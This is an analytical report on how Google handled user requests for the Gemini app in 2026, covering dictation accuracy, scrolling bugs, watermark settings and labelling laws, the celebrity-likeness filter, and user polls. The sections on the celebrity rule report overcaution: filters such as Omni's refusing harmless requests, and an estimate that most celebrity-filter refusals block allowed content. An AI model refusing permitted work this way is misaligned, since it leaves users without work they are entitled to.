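If someone says "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday at ten" and the app writes "Tuesday", one word in eight is wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. That mistake could make someone miss the appointment. Writing "the dentist appointment" for "my dentist appointment" would be harmless but give the same error rate. Mistakes in names, dates and numbers therefore matter more than the rate suggests.

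The measure has another weakness now that AI models tidy up speech as they transcribe it. If someone says "Um, move my dentist appointment to Thursday, no, Friday at ten", a good assistant would write "Move my dentist appointment to Friday at ten". This leaves out three of the eleven spoken words, so the error rate is 27%, even though the assistant wrote what the person meant. A tester has to decide in advance whether to compare the transcript with the literal words or with the intended message.

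The July dictation feature for the Mac produces polished text rather than a literal transcript, and most of Google's work on dictation after July also went into tidying up speech. In its release notes, Google describes people rambling, hesitating and correcting themselves while Gemini makes sense of it. The feature launched in English for everyone with the Mac app. It may well produce better text than the app's older dictation, but Google gave no error rate or comparison.

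Phones got something similar through Rambler, a dictation system for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, according to The Deep View, a podcast that interviewed a Google vice president about it. Rambler was already on the Pixel 11. On 10 November, *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that it was coming to the four Pixel 10 models, where it would remove "ums" and fix awkward sentences. The announcement *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) also lists the Motorola Signature 27 among the phones gaining new features.

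Rambler could help some of the people who complained in July, because a keyboard works in almost any text box. A Pixel 10 owner should be able to dictate a prompt in the Gemini app by tapping the keyboard's microphone instead of the app's own. But the request was for better dictation "in-app", and the app's microphone is a separate button that people with iPhones and other Android phones also use. Rambler doesn't help them unless Google has used the same technology for that button.

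In August Google also introduced a speech-to-text model called Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It could improve dictation in the Gemini app if Google used it there, but there is no known evidence that Google has done so.

The Mac feature and Rambler both fit Woodward's description of dictation as a priority. His team has not made public what it learned from the replies about the app itself. No measurement shows that dictation in the phone app makes fewer mistakes than it did in July.

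Anyone can test the next update with a recording. The tester records a script full of names, dates and numbers, then plays it to the app before and after the update, in the same room and at the same volume. If the true error rate fell from 8% to 5%, a script of about 1,050 words, or seven minutes of speech, would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 words, or 45 minutes. A longer script would be wise because errors come in clusters, since one misheard name can spoil the words around it. Using several speakers would also be wise, because an update that helps one accent may do little for another.

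### Scrolling

Scrolling is awkward in a chat with an AI model because the answer grows while the user is reading it. If someone is still on the second paragraph when Gemini writes the sixth, the app can either stay where the reader is or follow the new text down. Following the text pulls readers away from their place, but if the app never follows it, people may be left looking at an unchanging screen while the answer appears below.

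Other parts of the page also change height. The keyboard covers half the screen when it opens, and a picture that loads late pushes down the text beneath it. The richer answers that came with the May redesign added more elements that could shift, but it is unknown whether any of this caused the bugs users reported.

Google's promise to fix the bugs is one of the hardest for outsiders to check, because the company hasn't said what the bugs are. A convincing fix would need to work on both Android and iPhones, and in long chats with pictures as well as short ones.

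There is no known announcement of a fix, nor any known user report that scrolling now works properly. This lack of news is weaker evidence of inaction than it is for folders, because companies promote new features but often fix bugs without announcing it. Google's release notes for July have only two entries, for Gemini 3.6 Flash and for dictation on the Mac. Every entry from January to July announces a new model, feature, app or subscription plan. The notes omit even notebooks and chat branching, both of which Google launched in April, so they would be unlikely to mention a scrolling fix.

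Google also had many chances to fix the scrolling without announcing it, because much of the Gemini app's interface on Android comes with updates to the Google app. Android Authority was examining version 17.10 of that app in March and version 17.78 on 23 November. Any version released after 9 July could have fixed the scrolling or introduced a new fault. This evidence isn't enough to say that Google broke its promise, but Google has given users no way to tell whether it kept it.

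## Image watermarks and pictures of celebrities

In two of the requests on the July list, people asked Google to relax rules it had imposed on purpose. They wanted Nano Banana to make pictures without watermarks, and Google to "fix" the guardrails on celebrity likenesses. Someone who worries about faked photographs could reasonably see either change as a step backwards. Google made the visible watermark optional in most countries on 14 August 2026, five weeks after Woodward had promised only to discuss it. It has not announced any change to the celebrity rule.

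### What each mark can show

A picture from Nano Banana can carry three marks. The only visible one is the Gemini sparkle, a small logo that Google lays over the image. Anyone who sees it knows that AI was involved. But a picture without the sparkle could have come from another company's model, from a Gemini user whose images don't carry it, or from a camera.

SynthID is a watermark that Google puts in a picture by changing many pixels too slightly for people to notice. A detector later looks for the pattern of changes. Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and had put it on more than 20 billion pieces of content by November 2025, according to TechPlugged's *Google Adds AI-Image Detection to Gemini App Through SynthID Watermarking*. People can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether AI made it. A positive result is strong evidence that one of Google's models made or edited the picture, but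 it doesn't identify the user or show whether the picture is misleading. For example, the same watermark can be in an invented photo of a riot and in a real wedding photo that someone used Gemini to remove a stranger from.

The other invisible mark is C2PA metadata, a record attached to the file. The standard is set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Google sits on its steering committee, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The record can name the tool that made the picture and list later edits, and a digital signature lets software check that nobody has altered the record. C2PA metadata holds more detail than SynthID but is easier to lose, because many apps and websites don't keep it when people share pictures.

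The absence of a SynthID watermark is only weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose a website has 900 real photographs and 100 AI images, 40 of them from Google. A SynthID detector that found 95% of Google's images and raised no false alarms would flag 38. Of the 962 pictures left, 62 would still be AI images, so the share of AI images would fall only from 10% to about 6%.

The invisible marks also help only people who are suspicious enough to check. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* argued that a visible mark is useful when people come across a realistic image without context, but distracting when the image is obviously an illustration.

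### How the visible mark became optional

Before August, the visible mark depended on the user's subscription. In November 2025, Google decided to put the sparkle on images from free and Pro users but not on those from Ultra subscribers, so that professional work looked cleaner. There is no known change to that rule before July. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some Ultra subscribers were still finding the mark on their videos in March.

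The mark also caused practical problems for some users. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Lashari described using still images from Gemini as frames for video in Flow, Google's filmmaking tool. Flow treated the sparkle as an object in the scene, so it stayed in the video and sometimes moved or warped. In another post there, *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a user complained that the sparkle made clips from Omni, Google's video model, useless for anything from Instagram to a feature film, but didn't mind the invisible watermark.

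About two weeks after the July list, Android Authority found an unfinished option called "Watermark settings" in the code of the Google app. Woodward announced the finished version on 14 August and called it a "papercut fixed" in a post that Thurrott (2026) reproduced. The settings of Gemini and Flow now let users switch off the visible mark on new images, videos and songs. Google said it would add the option to Search but gave no date. SynthID and C2PA metadata stay in the file even when the visible mark is off.

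Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) linked the change to the July request. Woodward's announcement didn't restrict the setting to any plan, so free users in most countries got an option that only Ultra subscribers had before. He described the decision as "striking a balance here between creative control and safety", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*.

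Google therefore did more than its July answer required, though people who wanted every watermark gone could still call the request unmet. The invisible marks remain, but they don't get in the way of a presentation or a film, and European law obliges Google to include marks that software can read.

The change will make AI images harder to recognise for people who don't check pictures. The effect may be smaller than it seems, because many users who wanted a clean image were already removing the mark, as Tom's Guide noted.

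### What the laws require

Woodward was right in July that AI rules vary by country, but they explain only part of why Google uses the sparkle watermark. Google had already exempted Ultra subscribers from it, and labelling laws don't depend on the price of a subscription.

As the law firm Reed Smith explains, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, which develop AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers, which use AI systems in their work, must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic AI content that people could mistake for genuine recordings of real people, places or events.

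Google is the provider when Gemini makes an image, so this article requires Google to add a machine-readable mark, but not the sparkle. If an advertising agency uses Gemini to make a realistic fake of an actor, the agency has to tell the public that the image is AI-generated. Someone making a birthday card at home has no such duty, because the Act doesn't count people as deployers when their use is personal and non-professional.

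Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the business federation FEDIL says. Google was using SynthID and C2PA metadata well before either date. It has also signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, PPC Land reported. The European Commission says that marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and it is up to regulators to decide whether Google's meet that standard.

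The Act probably doesn't explain the marks that Ultra subscribers saw in March. PiunikaWeb reported that a volunteer expert on a Google forum had suggested Google might be adding them automatically in the EU and the UK because of the Act. But Article 50 was then almost five months from taking effect, it doesn't require providers to add a visible mark, and the UK isn't in the EU.

China and India go further by requiring visible labels as well as hidden ones. China's labelling measures have been in force since September 2025 and India's amended IT rules since February 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's AI law in March. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as Article 50.

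| Place | Visible label | Machine-readable mark | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | On deepfakes and some texts on public matters | On all synthetic audio, images, video and text | Providers for the hidden mark, deployers for the visible label |
| China | Yes, with an exception when a user asks for an unlabelled copy | Yes | AI services, with further duties for platforms and people who publish |
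| India | On realistic content | On realistic content, where technically feasible | Companies whose tools make the content, with further duties for large social networks |
| South Korea | A clear label or notice on realistic fakes | One permitted option for other content | Companies that offer generative AI |
| Vietnam | On content that imitates real people or events | On audio, images and video | Providers for the hidden mark, deployers for the visible label |
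| California | Providers must offer it as an option | Yes | Large providers |

According to Google's help page for Flow, Google automatically applies the visible mark for people who live in India, South Korea or Vietnam. Google had not published a list of countries for the Gemini setting when it announced the change, but Search Engine Journal thought the same three were likely.

Google's practice in these countries is broader than the laws require. The laws on visible labels there mostly concern realistic content, but Flow's page makes no exception for obviously unreal images such as a cartoon dog. Marking everything is probably simpler than using software to judge which pictures could fool someone.

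China is missing from Flow's list, although TechRadar's *You can now turn off visible watermarks for AI-made content in Gemini* names it as a country where the law requires visible marks. It is probably missing because Google has not offered the Gemini app in mainland China.

It is unclear whether Ultra subscribers in the other three countries can turn the mark off. Thairath's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026) passed on reports that they still could in Gemini, and added that work and school accounts would not get the setting. Flow's page has no exception for Ultra. Such an exception would also be hard to reconcile with India's rules, which forbid companies to let users remove a required label.

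California's law is the closest to what Google now does. It requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure and to let users choose whether to add a visible one. Google introduced its setting twelve days after the law took effect, though Woodward presented the setting as a response to users.

### What the celebrity rule blocks

Google has not published the exact terms of the celebrity rule. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* says that Gemini may remove an image when Google's systems detect a possible breach of its terms, including its rules on prohibited uses. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonation meant to deceive and sexual images of people without their consent, but it has no general ban on pictures of famous people.

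Google was more specific in August 2024, when it began to let Gemini make pictures of people again after a six-month pause. It said Gemini would not support photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. That statement applied to an older image model, and Google has since relaxed the rule for users' own faces. On its help page, Google now suggests that people use Nano Banana to see themselves with different hairstyles, and advertises that the model can keep a person's appearance the same across several images. Gemini can therefore reproduce a real face, and the restriction is Google's decision about whose face it may use.

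It is also unclear which pictures users wanted to make. 9to5Google reports the request as a call to "fix" the guardrails but gives no example of a blocked picture. Some users may have wanted portraits of film stars, while others may have wanted something else that the filter mistook for a celebrity. Android Authority assumed the first, joking that "deepfake creators" might prefer other models for now.

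Google's filters sometimes block harmless requests. In the forum post about Omni, a user complained that it had refused to show money on a stoop or a yeti talking to a girl on a busy sidewalk. Neither request involves a celebrity, and Omni makes video, so the complaint is only indirect evidence about Nano Banana.

A filter can annoy many innocent users even if it is rarely wrong. Google hasn't released real numbers, but in an invented example, 10,000 out of a million requests for pictures of people ask for a real celebrity. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would make 9,500 correct refusals and 9,900 mistaken ones. More than half of the refused requests would be for something allowed, such as an invented singer or an uncle who looks like an actor. Google could make the filter less sensitive, but more pictures of celebrities would then get through.

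### The arguments over famous faces

Satire is the best argument for a looser rule. Mocking powerful people is an old form of political speech, and in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the US Supreme Court protected even a crude parody of a well-known preacher, which readers could not reasonably have taken as fact. The EU's AI Act also treats deepfakes more leniently in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. It doesn't ban them, and although their makers must still disclose that the content is fake, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

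Fan art raises even fewer problems. A child's birthday card with a cartoon of a favourite footballer is unlikely to deceive or hurt anyone, and a rule that blocks it has a real downside and almost no benefit.

Users can also point to rival products, although these don't all support their case. In March 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT make pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out. That October, though, it stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful clips.

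One argument for the restriction is that fake pictures of celebrities can deceive people. The European Commission lists fraud, impersonation and misinformation at scale among the risks that led to the EU's transparency rules. A famous face makes a fake more useful to a fraudster, because people may trust an investment that a familiar actor seems to recommend. Pictures made without harmful intent can also mislead. In March 2023 many people mistook an AI picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat for a photograph, though anyone who saw the joke would have called it satire or fan art.

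Sexual images are the most serious harm. In January 2024 fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. The EU has since banned AI systems designed to make such images of people without their consent, with a transition period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to FEDIL. This harm is a strong reason to block sexual pictures of any real person, as Google's policy already does, but a much weaker reason to refuse non-sexual pictures, such as one of a singer riding a horse.

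Celebrities may have a legal claim even when a picture is neither sexual nor deceptive. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and appearance. A picture of a singer on someone's bedroom wall would rarely infringe this right, but the same picture on T-shirts for sale might. If Gemini refuses all requests for pictures of celebrities, Google doesn't have to guess which use someone intends.

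Google could instead allow more pictures and deal with abuse afterwards. It already has a complaints process for adults if someone has used the Gemini app to make an image or video of them without their consent. Google requires them to sign in with a personal account, upload the image or video, and prove with a live selfie that they are the person in it. They can't submit a complaint if Google's software finds that its AI didn't make the file. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict or block the account of the user responsible.

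This complaint process is a poor substitute for a filter for celebrities. A complaint doesn't remove the picture from the internet, which takes a separate request, and millions of people may have seen a fake before the celebrity sees it and takes a selfie. The process matters more for private people, because a filter that recognises film stars doesn't protect a schoolteacher whose neighbour uploads a photo of her.

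The August change to watermarks also made it riskier to loosen the celebrity rule. If Google dropped the restriction now, users in most countries could make a realistic picture of a politician with no visible sign that it came from AI. Google could avoid this by permitting only obvious cartoons of public figures, or by permitting realistic pictures but keeping the sparkle on them whatever the user's settings. Satirists and fans would get much of what they want, though the filter would have to distinguish cartoons from photographs as well as recognise faces. Woodward said the rule would stay as it is "right now", which leaves Google free to try something like this later.

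## What users said in the months after

Three months after the July list, most voters in two Android Authority polls were unhappy with Gemini. Over 60% thought it had got worse in recent months. Only 13% thought it was better than Google Assistant, which Google began removing from Android phones in September. The polls are weak evidence about Google's promises, because neither covered any of the ten requests and several other changes Google made that autumn annoyed people.

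### The two polls

The question in the October poll was "What's your experience with Gemini replacing Google Assistant?" Walker (2026) reported the results in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* on 22 October, after more than 1,300 votes.

| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| "It's a downgrade. I want Google Assistant back." | 42% |
| "It's a mixed bag. Some things work, others don't." | 20.9% |
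| "It's fine for AI tasks, but it struggles with basic commands" | 16.3% |
| "It's an improvement over Google Assistant." | 13% |
| "I haven't used Gemini as my assistant." | 7.8% |

Walker's headline is harsher than these numbers. Just over half the voters gave Gemini at least some credit, though most of them also thought it failed at some everyday tasks.

The result also depended on which readers voted. *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'* (Sharma, 2026) introduced the poll on 9 October in an article about a Reddit thread full of complaints, so the first voters had just been reading about Gemini's failures. *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026) ran the poll again five days later. A running count in that article showed that 46% of the first 909 voters called Gemini a downgrade and 10% called it an improvement. The totals later moved to 42%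 and 13%, which means that only about a third of the later voters chose "downgrade" and about a fifth chose "improvement". Gemini is unlikely to have changed enough in under two weeks to explain that difference.

The November poll opened in the same article on 14 October, below quotations from dissatisfied Reddit users. The question was, "Do you feel that Google Gemini has gotten worse in recent months?" *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people voted. Over 60% answered yes, just under 20% answered no, and 14.6% weren't sure. The other 5.6% didn't use Gemini. Excluding them, just under 65% thought it had got worse.

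The poll had no option for saying that Gemini had improved. Readers who thought it had could only choose "No, it hasn't", along with those who had noticed no change. The question also gave no starting date, so some "yes" voters may have had in mind a decline that came before the July list. One commenter wrote that Gemini was last good in December 2025, seven months before Woodward asked for complaints, and some of the Reddit threads that Walker collected date from June.

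Like the replies on X, these votes came from people who chose to respond, and a third poll suggests how unusual Android Authority's readers are. Oberoi (2026) reported in *The results are in* on 4 November that, of 1,315 voters, 71.3% paid for Gemini, 22.2% used the free version and about 6% didn't use it. About 76% of those who used Gemini therefore paid for it. At that rate, a billion users would include about 760 million subscribers to Gemini alone. Early in the year, Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* put paid subscriptions to all its consumer services, including YouTube, at just over 325 million.

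### Missed calls, timers and turnings

Most of the complaints Sharma collected were about tasks that Assistant used to do. One person wanted only to make phone calls, but Gemini usually failed, said the contact didn't exist, or called a nearby business with a similar name. Another had used Assistant mainly for kitchen timers and now asked a partner with an iPhone to set them. Others had to ask several times for an alarm, or could no longer quickly translate the text on their screen. In one case, Gemini wouldn't play music through YouTube Music and suggested going back to Assistant.

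People also disliked how much Gemini talked. They wanted a short confirmation but got explanations and apologies, and sometimes Gemini then didn't do the task.

Some of these faults overlap with the July list. When Gemini calls a business instead of a friend, it may have misheard the name, which is similar to the complaint about dictation. It may also have heard correctly and picked the wrong number, which is a failed tool call. The user can't tell which happened. None of the ten requests is about long-winded answers.

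The complaints about Android Auto, which puts a phone's maps, music and calls on the car's screen, are less closely related to the list. One driver used to get directions to a friend's house by naming the friend, but Gemini often failed to recognise the contact. Another reported that commands froze for a minute or two before the system cancelled them. Walker, who uses Gemini mostly in the car and on the phone, complained that it went off on tangents when asked for directions and tried to play songs in apps that weren't installed.

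Gemini for Home, the version of the assistant for smart speakers, was still in early access in August. TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* reported on 21 August that Google was fixing Spotify requests, broadcast messages and lighting control, while users complained about other missing and broken features.

Woodward had asked about the Gemini app, and no entry on the July list mentions cars or speakers. Google could have fulfilled all ten requests without helping a driver whose navigation command froze. The October poll didn't specify a device, so nobody knows how many "downgrade" votes came from people thinking of their car or speaker.

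### What else changed that autumn

Several changes reached users within about ten weeks, and a voter could have had any of them in mind.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 September | Google removes Assistant | People with Android phones, tablets and watches, and Android Auto drivers |
| 9 October | Google limits free accounts to Flash-Lite | Free users |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon arrives | Pro and Ultra subscribers |
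| By mid-October | Users can choose low, medium or high effort | Users of the models that offer the setting |
| 13 November | Google removes Pro models from the AI Plus plan | AI Plus subscribers |

Google had first planned to retire Assistant on phones in 2025. In August 2026 it emailed users that the removal would begin on 4 September and take several weeks. *Google Assistant entschwindet ab September 2026 von Android-Geräten* (Westphal, 2026) reported that people would also lose Assistant on headphones, but that speakers, smart displays, televisions and cars with Assistant built in would keep it for now. *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) reported on 28 September that the change was reaching phones widely. On phones from three manufacturers, Simons could no longer find the option to switch back to Assistant (*Google has started killing Assistant on phones in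 favor of Gemini*, 2026).

Removing Assistant could lower the average opinion of Gemini even if Gemini didn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 Gemini users are satisfied. Google then moves over 200 people who had chosen to keep Assistant, and only 60 of them like Gemini. Satisfaction falls from 70% to 63%, although none of the original users changed their mind.

The new plan limits made the app worse for some people. *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) reported that free users would keep only Flash-Lite, the lightest model in the app. In July they could use 3.5 Flash, and later 3.6 Flash. Google gave free users the new Hydrogen model in November, too late to have much effect on the polls.

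Google's AI Plus subscribers, who pay $4.99 a month, were to lose the Pro models from 13 November, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13*. Mehta dated this cut to 9 October, but Romero (2026), in *Gemini AI Plus subscribers will lose access to Pro models next month*, reported on 14 October that Google was emailing subscribers about the coming change. They therefore still had the Pro models when Android Authority published the result of its November poll.

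The plan limits can't directly explain most of that result. If the voters resembled those in Oberoi's poll, about 22% were free users. Even if all of them answered yes, they would make up little more than a third of those who thought Gemini had got worse. The rest would be subscribers who had not yet lost any models. Some of them may have voted yes out of annoyance at the cuts, which were unpopular with Android Authority's readers, according to *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026).

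Several subscribers on Reddit instead blamed the new effort settings. One wrote that the Pro model used to give fuller answers than Flash but now produced the same short summary, and that changing the effort level made no difference. A commenter on the November results estimated that answers had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five", but didn't explain how they had measured this.

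Google hasn't confirmed any of this, but it is plausible. Higher effort uses up a subscriber's allowance faster, so people have a reason to choose a lower setting. Cheaper plans also have smaller allowances. Under the limits introduced in May, AI Plus subscribers get twice the free allowance and Pro subscribers get four times, according to Google's help page. A newer model could beat its predecessor in tests at high effort and still give subscribers less thorough answers at low effort. This could explain why users complained during the same months that benchmark scores rose.

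Ordinary faults in the app are the cause most relevant to Woodward's promises, but the polls don't isolate them. The closest figure is the 16.3% who thought Gemini was fine for AI tasks but struggled with basic commands. If tool calls had improved as noticeably as Woodward suggested they would, fewer people should have chosen that answer in October than in July, but Android Authority didn't run the poll in July, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

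### A billion users

Google's own usage figures look much better. The app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and over 750 million by the start of 2026. On 22 July, two weeks after Woodward's question, Pichai (2026) reported 950 million monthly users in *Q2 2026 earnings call* and said daily users had tripled in a year. Google published *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) on 11 August.

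The measurement company Comscore also found growth in the United States, where Gemini's share of the prompts sent to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures and notes that Comscore didn't disclose the size of its panels.

Almost all of this growth came too early to be a response to the fixes. Comscore's figures stop in June, and Google announced the billionth user before it removed Assistant or cut the free plan. At the end of October Alphabet reported "1B+" users, which could mean 1.01 billion or 1.09 billion. Its results for that quarter didn't include numbers for daily users or paying subscribers, so they can't show whether people were using Gemini less often or cancelling.

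Even a precise count of monthly users wouldn't measure satisfaction. In *I canceled Google AI Plus after the downgrade*, Velasco (2026) gave up the subscription but kept using Gemini, and so still counts as a monthly user. An Android owner who misses Assistant and uses Gemini unhappily once a month may count too. If 60 million dissatisfied people stopped using the app while 110 million tried it for the first time, Google would report growth of 50 million.

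The iPhone figure is somewhat better evidence that people like the app. Google reported more than 100 million active users on iOS, where Gemini isn't the built-in assistant and most people have to install it. But Google published only one figure, so it doesn't show a trend.

App store ratings have a different weakness, in that old ratings can hide a change in new ones. If an app has 10 million ratings averaging 4.5 stars and the next 200,000 average only 3.5, the overall average falls to 4.48, a drop that is easy to miss. The average of each month's new ratings is more useful. Someone could also repeat Hossain and colleagues' analysis of the May written reviews on November's, to compare reviews from before and after the July list.

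The autumn models did better with testers than with Android Authority's voters. Carbon topped one index of AI models when Google announced it on 28 October, Rijo reported. But Google gave it first to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, so hardly any of the voters can have used it. Some ordinary users were also content. One commenter on the October poll told people considering an Android phone that Gemini worked fine on many of them.

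### Asking the same people twice

To find out whether opinion really fell, someone would have to put the same questions to the same randomly chosen users before and after the changes. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people are satisfied in July and 660 in December. If these are two separate samples, the 95% interval for the fall is 4 ± 4.1 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it. If they are the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 became dissatisfied and 60 became satisfied, the margin shrinks to

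1.96 × √(100 + 60 − 40² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points, and the fall is probably real. The survey would have to keep questioning people who stopped using Gemini, because otherwise the unhappiest users would drop out and satisfaction would appear to rise.

Such a survey could also separate the causes. Pro subscribers with iPhones who never used Assistant were unaffected by its removal and lost no models in the autumn. If they became less satisfied, the likely reasons are the new models, the effort settings or faults in the app. If satisfaction fell much further among former Assistant users on the same plan, the removal of Assistant probably accounts for most of the difference. The plan limits took effect five weeks apart, so a survey in late October could have compared free users, who had already lost Flash, with AI Plus subscribers, who still had the Pro models.

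Google should be able to tell from its records, without asking users, how often people repeat a request for a timer within a minute, cancel a call that Gemini has just placed, or undo a calendar event. If it published those rates for July and December, separately for phones, cars and speakers, users could see whether the failures they complained about had become rarer. The number of monthly users wouldn't measure that, and the number of requests could mislead, since someone who has to ask three times for one alarm makes three requests.
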